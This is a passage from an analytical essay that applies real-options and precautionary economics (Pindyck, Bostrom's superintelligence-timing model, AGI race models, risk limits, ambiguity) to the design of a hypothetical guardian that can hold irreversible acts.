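It also requires what Plaut and colleagues call *local generalization*, which means an action the mentor considers right in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. In their example, a 3.1-millimeter spot on an X-ray probably carries much the same risk of cancer as a 3-millimeter one, so a doctor's advice about one is useful for the other. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 millimeters, the agent would need a measure of similarity that treated the two spots as different.

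The agent becomes independent very slowly if describing a situation takes many numbers. With n numbers and T decisions, the guaranteed share of decisions on which it asks falls in proportion to T^(−1/(2n + 2)). Leaving out constant factors, these are the shares for a million decisions:

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Share of decisions on which the agent asks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 3 | 18% |
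| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 93% |

With ten numbers, halving the share takes about four million times as many decisions. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not ready for practical use. They suggest that the agent would need to ask far fewer questions if it started with a record of past decisions.

### Where a guardian would lack a mentor

The guarantee is only relative to the mentor, so if the mentor would choose Hell, the agent will learn to choose it too. A guardian reviewing a dam or a new drug can consult people who have seen many dams or drugs succeed and fail. Nobody has that experience with settling a galaxy, and an adviser's confidence would not replace it.

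The other difficulty is that the method assumes the agent can measure exactly how far each new situation is from earlier ones, and that it sees everything relevant about them. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which researchers have not yet built. A guardian might treat founding a colony on another planet as similar to founding one on another continent and miss a difference that matters, such as whether anyone could later stop the colonists.

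The guarantee also applies to the average over a long run of decisions, but a guardian might make only a few of its most important decisions. If an early one settles the outcome, later improvement in the average would help little.

A guardian could still adopt two useful habits from the method. It could record the situation in which each piece of advice was given, and ask again whenever a new case differed in an important way. It could also ask about randomly chosen cases that it thought it understood. Both habits would help to catch advice that people had applied to cases it didn't fit.

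Advisers may disagree about values as well as facts. The mentor in the theorem has one fixed rule, but a philosopher and a priest may give opposite answers about whether to alter human nature. A long reflection could be seen as a way to try to produce better mentors before asking them, though this again depends on being able to tell moral learning from drift.

### Wait, try or ask

Waiting, small trials and outside advice can be compared by how much each could improve the decision. In the earlier example, land is worth 100 if preserved and either 180 or nothing if developed. We assume for now that delay, research and advice cost nothing.

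| What people do | Value |
|---|---|
| Develop everything now | 90 |
| Preserve everything and learn nothing | 100 |
| Wait for research that has a 25% chance of finding the answer | 110 |
| Follow an adviser who is right 75% of the time | 117.5 |
| Run a trial on 10% of the land that has a 70% chance of finding the answer | 124 |
| Follow an adviser who is right 90% of the time | 131 |

If an adviser is right with probability c whichever use is better, the advice is worth 90c + 50, as the verdict of a long reflection was in the earlier dam example. The adviser must therefore be right more than two-thirds of the time for the advice to be better than waiting for the research, and more than about 82 percent of the time for it to be better than the trial.

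The trial's value was calculated on the assumption that it stays contained. If a leak would commit all of the land to development, the trial would still be better than waiting as long as the chance of a leak was below about 42 percent. But if a leak would also cause a loss of 2,000 elsewhere whenever development proved bad, the chance would have to be below 1.4 percent for the trial to be better. When an act could do enormous harm, a guardian should therefore check how well the trial is contained before considering how much could be learned from it.

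A guardian should usually seek advice first, because asking commits nobody to anything and may reveal that a past case already answers the question. If competent advisers are available and the new case closely resembles ones they know, the guardian can act on their advice. If they don't know the answer, but a failure would stay small and the results would apply to the larger decision, the guardian should allow a trial. Waiting is best when research or experience elsewhere will probably provide the answer without the act, soon enough to justify postponing its benefits.

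A guardian can also use waiting, small trials and outside advice in sequence. Advisers can help design a safer trial, and the people who run it can advise on the next one, so a guardian might move from ten schools to a hundred without relying on a guess about all of them. If an act can't be tried on a small scale and no adviser has experience of it, the guardian can only wait for knowledge that arrives without the act. If no such knowledge is coming, the guardian faces the same choice as at the fork between Heaven and Hell, and must decide on the evidence it already has.

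## Counting the costs of delay and the effect of rivals

When a guardian waits to learn more, the delay harms other people, and some of that harm is permanent. A firm that scraps its machines to comply with a ban cannot get them back if the ban proves unnecessary. Patients who die while regulators study a drug cannot benefit from its later approval. A block with effects like these is itself irreversible, so a guardian should test its own blocks as strictly as the acts it reviews.

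### Two irreversibilities that pull in opposite directions

As the case of warming showed, both preventing damage and allowing it can be hard to undo. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) calls unrecoverable spending on pollution controls a sunk cost, which is a reason to wait. He calls the prevention of lasting damage a "sunk benefit", which is a reason to hurry.

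Pindyck (2001) works through an example in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*. Factories emit 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year, and 2 percent of the accumulated stock disappears naturally each year. Each ton does $20 of damage every year it remains. Ending the emissions permanently costs $2 billion, none of it recoverable. In ten years everyone will learn whether the yearly damage from then on is $10 or $30 a ton, which are equally likely. The discount rate is 4 percent.

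Over its lifetime, a ton does damage worth 20/(0.04 + 0.02), or $333. Emitting 300,000 tons a year forever therefore does damage with a present value of $2.5 billion. The policy costs $2 billion, so its NPV is $0.5 billion and the usual rule is to adopt it now. If people wait, they will adopt it only if the damage turns out to be $30, in which case the policy will be worth $3.75 billion, a gain of $1.75 billion after its cost. Half of that gain, discounted over ten years, is $0.587 billion, which is $87 million more than the NPV of adopting now.

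Bernanke's comparison of the expected mistake with the cost of delay explains the result. If the damage proves to be $10, the policy will have cost $2 billion for a benefit of $1.25 billion. The next table, calculated from Pindyck's figures, shows both sides of the comparison in billions of dollars.

| Case | Expected mistake that waiting avoids | Cost of delay | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.25 | 0.16 | Wait |
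| The stock shrinks by 1% a year instead of 2% | 0.17 | 0.33 | Adopt now |
| The damage will be $0 or $40 | 0.67 | 0.16 | Wait |
| Both of these changes | 0.67 | 0.33 | Wait |
| 90% of the policy's cost is recoverable | 0.07 | 0.16 | Adopt now |

The second row is a case of greater irreversibility, as Pindyck says, but slower decay also raises the total damage from $2.5 billion to $3 billion. In this model, permanence matters only because it increases total damage. If each ton did less harm per year, so that the total stayed at $2.5 billion, waiting would still be right.

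In the third row, the case for waiting is stronger even though the worst case is worse. The average damage is unchanged, so only the harmless outcome matters, because that is the one in which people would regret having acted. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle", the mirror image of Bernanke's.

People can also cut only part of their emissions. Suppose the first ton costs $4,000 to eliminate and each further ton costs slightly more. If people can make only one cut, Pindyck finds that they should wait, then cut about 4,000 tons if the damage is low and 212,500 if it is high. But if they can cut in two stages, under the same assumptions they should cut about 56,000 tons now and more later only if the damage is high, because the cheapest cuts are worth making before anyone knows how bad the damage is.

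A policy that can start in any year has its own threshold for adoption. In Pindyck's main case, its benefits must exceed twice its cost. Pollution controls restrict a possibly harmful activity, much as a guardian's blocks do. A guardian that required a large margin for everyone else's acts but none for its own blocks would therefore block too much.

All this assumes that damage grows in proportion to pollution, which fails near a point of no return. Suppose that ten more years of emissions have a 1 percent chance of causing a further loss of $20 billion in today's money, and that adopting the policy now would prevent it. The expected loss is $200 million, more than the $87 million advantage of waiting, so people should adopt the policy now. The case for acting early is weaker if people may already have crossed the point, because the policy may then come too late to prevent this loss. Once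 the chance of that exceeds about 57 percent, the sunk cost again outweighs the expected benefit of acting now, and people should wait.

### Benefits that cannot be postponed

Discounting treats a delayed benefit as a smaller one. That works for a factory, whose owner loses a year of sales if it opens a year late, but it works less well for a cure, because the people it saves later are not the ones who died waiting for it.

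Suppose a new treatment would save 1,000 lives a year but has a 2 percent chance of a hidden defect that would eventually kill 100,000 people, with no way to stop it after the first use. The expected loss from the defect is 2,000 lives, so a study that is certain to find any defect is worth a delay of up to two years. A study with an even chance of finding it is worth up to one year. A ten-year study would lead to 10,000 deaths from the delay and prevent 2,000 on average.

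Because the harm from false blocks is easy to overlook, a guardian should record how many people are expected to die as a result of each month a block lasts, and who they are likely to be.

### When to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies this reasoning to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them if it is safe, but might kill everybody if it is not.

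The first step is a go/no-go test. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old today, they would have about 1,400. With x as the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97 percent. If a safe launch added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. The test compares acting now with never acting, so it is the NPV rule with years of life in place of money and has the same flaw. Bostrom has said in discussion that the test does not show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable.

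The next model allows for waiting. Let P be the chance of catastrophe if the launch is today, and s the rate at which safety research reduces it. (A fall of 10 percent a year corresponds to an s of 0.105.) Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying before a launch, 1/40, and m₁ the chance after a safe one, 1/1,400. Each year of waiting improves the odds of a safe launch, but some people die first. Solving the model gives a simple rule, which is to launch when P has fallen to

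(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years in place of 31. A reader spotted the slip, and the formula confirms it.)

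A long wait is right only if the starting risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. If research is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little.

These numbers change a good deal with the model's assumptions. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch immediately. If people discount the future by 3 percent a year, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If life after a safe launch would also be twice as good as life now, launching immediately is best again.

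In the model so far, waiting makes the act safer but provides no new information, so the gain from waiting is not quasi-option value. Bostrom also models safety tests whose results can change the launch date. Learning from these tests has value both in a scenario where they lengthen the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and in one where they shorten it from 6.3 to 4.2 years.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. In one scenario, risk falls at 70 percent a year for about four months, at 25 percent for the next year, and slowly after that. The best pauses last 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, depending on the starting risk, and each ends when a phase of faster research does. A guardian could likewise tie the length of a block to how fast people are still learning, rather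 than to a fixed date.

### How a pause can go wrong

In these models, one decision-maker chooses the date and everyone complies. Bostrom warns that real pauses could make things worse. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people unwilling to accept a later one. If a pause exempts national security, the work may move to the military. If computer hardware keeps improving during the pause, AI may advance in a sudden, more dangerous leap when it ends. Enforcing a pause may require a control apparatus that outlasts its purpose.

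The most relevant warning for a guardian is that a temporary pause may never end. The rule above does not recommend an endless pause, since the risk falls every year and the remaining wait gets shorter. But people may keep putting off the end of the pause, like a swimmer who resolves to enter cold water and keeps delaying. Even people who don't procrastinate could pause forever if the decision always belonged to those healthy enough to prefer a few more decades of safety work, because others like them would be in charge once those decades had passed. Bostrom thinks competition would usually prevent this, and worries most about a single dominant actor or an international body with wide discretion over timing, such as a reflection guardian.

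Delay also harms some people more than others. The old and the sick may not live to see a later launch, and the poor and miserable have less to lose from a risky one. A guardian staffed by healthy, comfortable people would tend to underestimate how much blocking a launch harms everyone else.

### Who counts

Bostrom's calculation covers only people alive today. He deliberately leaves future generations to later work, but this restriction largely determines the answer. If a launch kills everyone, the model counts the lost years of about eight billion people and nothing for anyone who would have come after them.

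A reader commenting on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* worked out what would happen if people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the wait before launch grows from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch drops from 19 percent to about 6 percent.

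If the aim is only that humanity survives, ordinary deaths no longer count against waiting. The only thing that does is the yearly chance, y, that something other than superintelligence destroys humanity first. If a safe launch would remove that danger, the best time to launch is when P has fallen to y/(y + s). The following figures again start from a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year.

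| What counts | Yearly loss from waiting | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 2.5% | 19% | 8 months |
| Humanity's survival, with high other risks | 1% | 9% | 8 years |
| Humanity's survival, with moderate other risks | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |
| Humanity's survival, with low other risks | 0.01% | 0.09% | 51 years |

An earlier model of the same trade-off, Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), also found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish actors would accept more. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delay tends to lower the total risk if the danger from AI is high compared with all other existential risks, and to raise it if that danger is comparatively low. Judging by the formula, waiting must also make AI safer for delay to lower the total risk. If s were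 zero, delay would add other risks without reducing the danger from AI.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who has written about AI risk for years, finds Bostrom's paper reckless. He argues in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom cannot escape responsibility by calling the restriction to living people a mere assumption, because publishing that analysis first is a choice with consequences. He also objects that the model counts years of well-being rather than what people want. He thinks most people would refuse to accept even a 1 percent chance of being killed in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He says nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

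Bostrom replies to such critics that the paper examines one part of a larger moral view, which he does not fully endorse, and that working out the consequences can be useful whoever ends up deciding. That is a fair defense of the mathematics but a weaker one of the surgery comparison, since a failed operation kills one consenting patient and leaves the patient's grandchildren alive. But Häggström's point about consent also applies to a guardian, because people who die waiting for a cure it has blocked haven't agreed to that either.

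### When a rival can act first

If a country postpones building a dangerous technology, another country may build it instead. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) models this as a race between two countries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the mental work people can. In the model, the first country to deploy AGI takes nearly everything, but a catastrophe would ruin both, whoever caused it.

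A simplified example with invented numbers shows why such a race is hard to stop. The prize is worth 100 to the winner, deployment costs 10, and there is a 30 percent chance that it goes wrong and each country loses 1,000. Deploying first has an expected value of 70 − 300 − 10 = −240.

| | If the rival holds back | If the rival would deploy |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −240 | −240 |
| Hold back | 0 | −300 |

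Both countries would be better off if neither deployed. But a country that is sure its rival will deploy does better by going first. The expected loss of 300 is the same either way, so only the prize and the cost of deployment affect its choice. Making the catastrophe ten times worse would not change that choice. Tan calls the range of cases where countries deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region".

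The investment threshold implied that the risk of losing an option can never justify an act whose expected costs exceed its benefits. This case is an exception because a country that loses the race still faces the catastrophe, whereas a firm that lost its option just got nothing.

Tan argues that smaller disasters would not stop the race, because the prize would remain. In the example, even if a warning raised the estimated chance of ruin from 30 to 50 percent, each country would still do better by going first if it expected its rival to deploy. Well-meaning countries may be even keener to race. If a country thinks the chance of ruin is 30 percent if it goes first and 50 percent if its rival does, its gain from going first rises from 60 to 260.

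Liability could restore the value of waiting by making whichever country deploys bear an additional loss of its own if ruin follows. In the example, the gain of 60 disappears once that loss exceeds 200, because the country has a 30 percent chance of bearing it. If the country thinks its rival would be more dangerous, the loss must exceed about 870. Sharing the prize also works, but here the winner would have to give the loser about 43 of the 100 after a successful deployment.

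Nobody can collect damages after a global catastrophe, and no court can easily make a great power pay them. In the example, an advance charge of 60 for deploying would have the same effect as a liability of 200, but somebody would still have to enforce the charge.

The cancellation also depends on being sure that the rival will deploy. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000, holding back is better when the chance that the rival deploys is below 80 percent. If the loss would be 10,000, holding back is better unless that chance exceeds 98 percent. The size of the disaster therefore does deter people who have some reason to think their rival will hold back too. Inspections that give each country such a reason could help more than further proof of a danger that both may already accept.

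### Whose restraint preserves the option?

The same arithmetic applies to any block. In the original dam example, waiting for the survey is worth 40 more than building at once, before subtracting the cost of delay. Suppose another party may flood the valley first, with probability c. The expected gain from waiting is then 40(1 − c) minus the cost of delay. If the delay costs 15, waiting is worthwhile only if c is below 62.5 percent.

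That condition can be hard to meet when many parties can act. If each of 20 outsiders independently has a 5 percent chance of flooding the valley before the results arrive, the chance that none does is only 36 percent. The gain from waiting then falls to about 14, which is less than the cost of delay, so the guardian isn't justified in stopping the one builder who would listen.

When one party holds back, an option stays open only if others cannot close it or choose not to. A guardian should therefore multiply the option value by the chance that the option will still be open when the new information arrives.

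Bostrom's comparison of different pauses shows that wider coverage can make a pause harder to end. A leading developer can use its lead to take precautions, but this pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. At the time of writing, he put the likely lead at a few months, so the pause could last only about that long. A government could impose a longer one, but only within its reach. A strictly enforced worldwide ban would protect the option best, because the work could not continue anywhere. It would also be the hardest to end, because no one outside it could show that the danger had passed.

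### Options in the wrong hands

The value of keeping an option open depends on what later people will do with it. One common argument for preventing human extinction is that survivors could still choose extinction if the future turned out to be bad, whereas extinction cannot be reversed. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, an essay on the EA Forum, replies that the worst futures are those where nobody decent is in control. Tyrants or hostile AI systems would not end a civilization to stop the suffering it caused. The essay concludes that, as well as preventing extinction, people should work on making the future better if humanity survives.

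To allow for this, let O be the gain from waiting if later people use the option well, and g the chance that they do. If they otherwise ignore what they have learned and do what people would have done today, waiting is worth gO more than acting now, before the cost of delay. With O at 40 and g at 60 percent, the gain is 24. If there is also a chance h that they use the option for harm, with an extra loss of H, the gain is

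gO − hH

With h at 10 percent, a possible loss of more than 240 would make waiting worse than acting.

Multiplying averages can be misleading because people may be least likely to use the option well where it matters most. Suppose half of all futures go well, and in those the option is worth 10 and people have a 90 percent chance of using it properly. In the other half, it is worth 70 but the chance is only 10 percent. The average option value is 40 and the average chance of good use is 50 percent, so multiplying the averages gives a gain of 20. Multiplying within each kind of future and then averaging gives the correct gain of 8.

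The reply is that this reduces option value but does not eliminate it. Lukas Gloor, a researcher the essay quotes in support, accepts that later people will know more about the world and will still have some dangers left to reduce, even in futures that go fairly well. So g is above zero, and people can raise it, for example by keeping power divided and making sure leaders can be removed.

Harm counts against waiting only if acting now would prevent it. Building the dam today would not stop a future tyrant from flooding the next valley, so that harm does not belong in H. But some acts, such as destroying the last samples of a deadly virus, would permanently prevent a terrible use. A guardian that blocked the destruction to keep options open would also preserve a future tyrant's option to release the virus.

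## Writing a decision rule for the guardian

Arrow and Fisher's planner controls the land, and McDonald and Siegel's firm owns the right to invest. Each benefits from what it learns by waiting and bears the losses from delay. A reflection guardian would hold a veto over other people's projects, so other people would lose the benefits it postponed. The economists did not write about such an authority, so a decision rule for it applies their results to a new kind of decision-maker.

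A veto also gives less control than ownership. A guardian that dislikes a design can only say what it would allow; it cannot build a different one, as an owner could. It also should not stop a reversible act, however foolish the act looks, whereas an owner can drop a project for any reason.

A guardian may owe more caution than an owner in one respect. In *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*, Bishop and Scott compare the present generation to a trustee. American courts expect trustees to take fewer risks with other people's property than business owners take with their own, and to protect that property before trying to increase it. The comparison fits a guardian fairly well, except that the people who lose from a delay are among those the guardian serves.

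### The order of the questions

For one proposed act, the guardian could proceed as follows:

1. Estimate the chance that nobody could undo the act by the time people might want to. Say who would undo it, how, and at what cost. If the chance is negligible, permit the act.
2. Ask what people could learn that would change the decision, where the knowledge would come from, how likely it is to arrive, and by when.
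3. Price the delay. Say what each year of waiting costs, who bears that cost, and whether someone else may act in the meantime.
4. Look for a design that would be easier to undo, or for a trial that would stay contained, and ask the first three questions about that too.
5. Permit the act, hold it for a fixed time, or refuse this design.

The last step compares the gain from acting early with the expected regret, which is the average cost of going ahead with something that people later wish they had not done. In the letters of the cut-off rule for a single act, it is

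(1 − q) × [pL + (1 − p)c]

Here 1 − q is the chance that people come to reject the act, p the chance that nobody can undo it, L the loss if they can't, and c the cost of undoing it if they can.

A hold is right if the regret it is likely to prevent exceeds the loss from delay. If no useful evidence is likely to arrive in time, the guardian has to decide with what it knows. It should permit the act if the total expected benefit exceeds the expected regret, and otherwise refuse the design. A refusal should leave the applicant free to return with new evidence or a better design, because a permanent ban loses the value of being able to choose again.

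### Self-replicating probes

Suppose a group wants to launch space probes that mine asteroids and build copies of themselves, and that reflection will show within a year whether this was a good idea. All the numbers here are invented. Launching a year early gains 1. There is a 20 percent chance that reflection would reject the launch. In that case, the loss would be 500 if nobody could stop the probes, or 1 for stopping them if somebody could.

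The original design has no way to call the probes back, and engineers put the chance that nobody could stop them at 90 percent. The expected regret is

0.2 × (0.9 × 500 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 90

This is far more than 1, so the guardian should hold the launch. At step 4, it asks whether the probes could obey a recall signal. The engineers come back with a design that has only a 0.1 percent chance of being unstoppable. The expected regret is now

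0.2 × (0.001 × 500 + 0.999 × 1) ≈ 0.3

That is less than 1, so the guardian should permit the new design. With these stakes, any design with less than a 0.8 percent chance of being unstoppable would pass.

The probes make copies, however, and a single copy that fails to respond to the recall signal can go on making more. If each copy independently has a one-in-a-million chance of losing the recall instruction, the chance that at least one has lost it is about 0.1 percent at 1,000 copies and about 65 percent after twenty doublings, when there are about a million copies. The permit should therefore cap the number of copies at about 8,000, where the chance reaches the 0.8 percent cut-off, until the verdict is in or the engineers reduce the error rate.

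If stopping the probes cost 6 instead of 1, expected regret would exceed the gain from starting a year early, even with a perfect recall signal, so an owner should wait. The guardian should still permit the launch, because the launch is reversible and the guardian has no power over reversible acts.

The verdict may also take much longer than a year. If each year of delay reduces value by 1 unit, holding the original design is worthwhile for up to 90 years when the verdict is certain to arrive by then, and for up to about 22 years when the chance is one in four. Even with a certain verdict, holding it for 10,000 years would be worthwhile only if the possible loss were more than 55,000 units.

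Over such periods the discount rate matters greatly, and nobody knows the right one. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, points out that $100 due in a century is worth about $14 today at 2 percent a year and about $2 at 4 percent. If both rates are equally likely, the average present value is about $8, which corresponds to a rate of 2.6 percent, lower than the 3 percent average of the two rates. A guardian that is unsure of the rate should therefore average the present values, which gives the far future more weight than averaging the rates would.

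### When to renew a hold

American courts already use something like a hold, the preliminary injunction. It freezes a situation until the trial, but a judge can issue one only if the person asking for it shows that irreparable harm is likely otherwise. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) similarly describes precaution against irreversible harm as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while people acquire new information. The premium is wasted if nobody uses the freeze to learn more.

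A hold should therefore lapse on its end date unless the guardian can make a new case for renewing it. The guardian would have to name a result that is still on its way and show that it could change the decision and is worth the further delay. The years already lost don't count for or against renewal, since nobody can recover them. Continued uncertainty is not enough to justify renewal, because it may never be resolved.

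Suppose the guardian holds the original probe design for 20 years. It thinks there is a 50 percent chance that philosophers can answer the question at all, and a 90 percent chance that they will do so in that time if they can. The chance of an answer is then 45 percent, so the hold reduces expected regret by about 40 and causes a loss of at most 20.

Twenty years later there is still no answer. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the question is answerable has fallen from 50 percent to about 9 percent. A second hold of the same length would prevent only about 7 of expected regret, and even one more year would cost slightly more than it was worth. The guardian should let the hold lapse, even though the probes are as dangerous as before. If the philosophers had found a promising new method, with a 30 percent chance of an answer within ten years, renewing the hold for ten years would prevent 27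 of expected regret and cost 10.

New facts about the act, such as evidence that it is harder to undo than people thought, can also justify renewing the hold. But if a rival has already launched similar probes, a hold may no longer preserve anything.

Once the hold has lapsed, the guardian must decide on present evidence. If the project has a total expected benefit of 240 and an expected regret of 90, the calculation favors launching, even with an 18 percent chance of irreversible harm. Few people would want a guardian to approve that launch, but the calculation for single acts contains no rule against it.

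### A limit on total risk

The same gap appears when the guardian permits many acts that are each fairly safe. If 1,000 acts each have an independent 0.1 percent chance of causing irreversible harm, the chance of at least one such harm is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63 percent

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) base their case for precaution on the argument that someone who takes a small risk of ruin, survives, and finds it reasonable to take the same risk again will eventually be ruined.

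The permits could still have been right despite the 63 percent. If the benefit of each act exceeds its expected harm, and the benefits and harms simply add up, then the total benefit of all 1,000 acts exceeds their total expected harm. The case for a limit comes from the guardian's purpose. A long reflection is useful only if people finish it with their main choices still open, so a guardian that probably loses one of those choices along the way has failed at its task, even if every permit was justified on its own.

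The guardian's errors are also likely to be in the same direction if it uses one method for all 1,000 acts. If the true chance of irreversible harm is 0.3 percent for each act, the chance of at least one such harm is 95 percent. Losses of the same kind may also get worse as they accumulate, since losing the last wild valley is worse than losing the first of many.

Space agencies have worked under a limit of this kind. According to the National Academies' *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006), the international Committee on Space Research agreed in 1969 to keep the chance of contaminating a planet to at most 1 in 1,000 over the whole period of biological exploration. The aim, much like a reflection guardian's, was to keep a planet clean until scientists had found out what was there. Planners at the time expected 64 flights toward Mars by 2000, according to the report. Dividing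 the limit equally among them would have allowed each flight a risk of about 1 in 64,000.

A guardian could likewise limit the total chance of irreversible harm to, say, 1 percent over the next hundred years and subtract the risk of each act it permits. Ten acts that each carry a 0.1 percent risk would use up the limit. The recallable probe would use only 0.02 percent, because it causes irreversible harm only if it proves unstoppable and is also rejected on reflection. The original design carries an 18 percent risk, so the guardian could not permit it under this limit.

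With a fixed limit on risk, the guardian should favor the acts with the most benefit per unit of risk, rather than approve applications in the order they arrive. It should add up the risks of a project split into small applications, and reserve part of the limit for past acts whose harm may not have appeared yet. It also needs to know which risks are correlated. If one recallable probe is rejected on reflection, the others probably will be too, so 1,000 such designs have about a 13 percent chance of causing irreversible harm, compared with 18 percent if the verdicts were independent.

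Taleb and colleagues go further and would treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if ruin were inevitable. That conclusion holds only if people keep taking risks of about the same size. If the risk were 0.1 percent in the first decade and halved in every later one, the total risk would never reach 0.2 percent. So the guardian can set a risk limit above zero, but if it expects to keep permitting risky acts, it has to make later ones safer than earlier ones.

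### When nobody agrees on the probabilities

So far everyone has accepted the 20 percent chance that reflection would reject the probes. In practice, philosophers would argue about that number and engineers about the recall signal. Economists call uncertainty without known odds *Knightian uncertainty*, or ambiguity, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risk, where the odds are known.

The guardian should first check whether disagreement among advisers affects the decision. Suppose they put the chance of rejection anywhere from 5 to 40 percent. Their estimates of the chance that the probes are unstoppable range from 50 to 99 percent for the original design and from 0.05 to 2 percent for the recallable one.

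| Design | Expected regret, most hopeful advisers | Expected regret, most worried advisers | Gain from a year's early start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.5 | 198 | 1 |
| Recallable | 0.06 | 4.4 | 1 |

All the advisers should agree to hold back the original design. They disagree about the recallable one, but better engineering can settle that dispute without resolving the moral question. If tests showed that the recallable design's chance of being unstoppable was below 0.3 percent, even advisers who see a 40 percent chance of rejection should agree to launch it.

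Some disputes will remain after this check. One suggestion is to treat every possibility as equally likely when there is no reason to favor any. Bishop and Scott show that the chance of an outcome then depends on how the possibilities are divided, even when the facts stay the same. In their example, a dam may wipe out a fish by cooling the river. If the possibilities are extinction and survival, the chance of extinction is one half. But the fish could survive either because the water stays warm enough or because silt creates new spawning grounds. If these count as separate possibilities, the chance of extinction falls to one third.

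Another suggestion is *maximin*, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Bishop and Scott find some support for it in a result by Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz, who showed that under some plausible conditions, a rational person who cannot assign any probabilities will consider only the best and worst outcomes. But under maximin, people would have to save a species even if doing so cost only one dollar less than the worst loss anyone can imagine.

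Maximin can also give opposite answers for two equally plausible descriptions of the same choice, as Ready and Bishop (1991) found for saving a species in *Endangered Species and the Safe Minimum Standard*. Suppose saving a plant costs 1 and an uncured disease costs 100. If the plant is known to contain the cure but the disease may never strike, the most we can lose is 1 by saving the plant and 100 by letting it die, so maximin favors saving it. If the disease is already here but the plant may not contain the cure, the most we can lose is 101 by saving the plant and 100 by letting it die, so maximin favors letting it die.

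Palmini (1999), in *Uncertainty, risk aversion, and the game theoretic foundations*, argues that game theory can justify preservation after all. One way is to compare regrets instead of losses. In both versions, saving the plant leads to a regret of at most 1, and losing it to a regret of up to 99. For the original probe design, though, a hold of N years risks a regret of N and launching risks a regret of 500 − N, so this rule would justify a hold of up to 250 years. The limit was only 90 years when we counted the 20 percent chance, because this rule ignores how unlikely the regret is.

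#### The safe minimum standard

Economists who distrust probabilities in such cases often prefer the *safe minimum standard*, an idea from Siegfried Ciriacy-Wantrup. In Bishop's version, from *Endangered Species and Uncertainty* (1978), society should avoid extinction unless the cost is unacceptably large. Bishop and Scott describe the standard as a soft constraint. Economists assume that the species survives and work out what this costs, and society then decides whether the cost is too high.

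For the probes, the guardian would presume that it should hold the original design, publish the resulting loss of 1 a year, and ask whether that loss is excessive. Nobody would have to agree on the 20 percent. This approach also suits cases where people cannot list what might go wrong, which Bishop and Scott call "nescience".

The standard does not define "unacceptably", so it cannot answer Pindyck's question of how precautionary a policy should be when nobody knows where a tipping point lies. He asks, seriously, whether countries should cut their greenhouse gas emissions to 1930 levels. Bishop treats the acceptable cost as a question of fairness between generations, and a guardian should not settle that question alone. A legislature or a citizens' assembly could set the acceptable cost in advance, so that the guardian does not decide after the fact what its own caution is worth.

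#### Does ambiguity favor waiting?

Real-options theory gives a more exact answer for decision-makers who judge every option by the worst probabilities they find credible. *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (Nishimura and Ozaki, 2002) studies a firm that must build a factory to use its patent. The firm is unsure how fast its profits will grow and assumes the lowest rate in a range.

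The next table applies their formula to a factory that costs 100. The discount rate is 4 percent, the volatility of profits is 20 percent, and the firm expects no growth in profits.

| Lowest growth rate the firm considers credible | Yearly profit at which the factory breaks even | Yearly profit at which the firm should build | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| −2% | 6 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
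| −4% | 8 | 11.1 | 3.1 |

More ambiguity makes the firm wait for a higher profit. This extra caution comes entirely from valuing the factory more pessimistically, while the margin for waiting shrinks. Ambiguity also lowers the value of the patent, whereas higher volatility raises it.

Miao and Wang's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise* (2004) shows that ambiguity can also make people act sooner. In their example, a project costs 145 and is worth 100 today, and its value rises or falls by half in each of two periods. The investor values money one period away at a fifth of money today. With even odds of a rise, the investor should wait for two rises before investing. An investor who thinks the chance of a rise may be as low as one in four should invest after the first, because waiting for a second no longer looks worthwhile.

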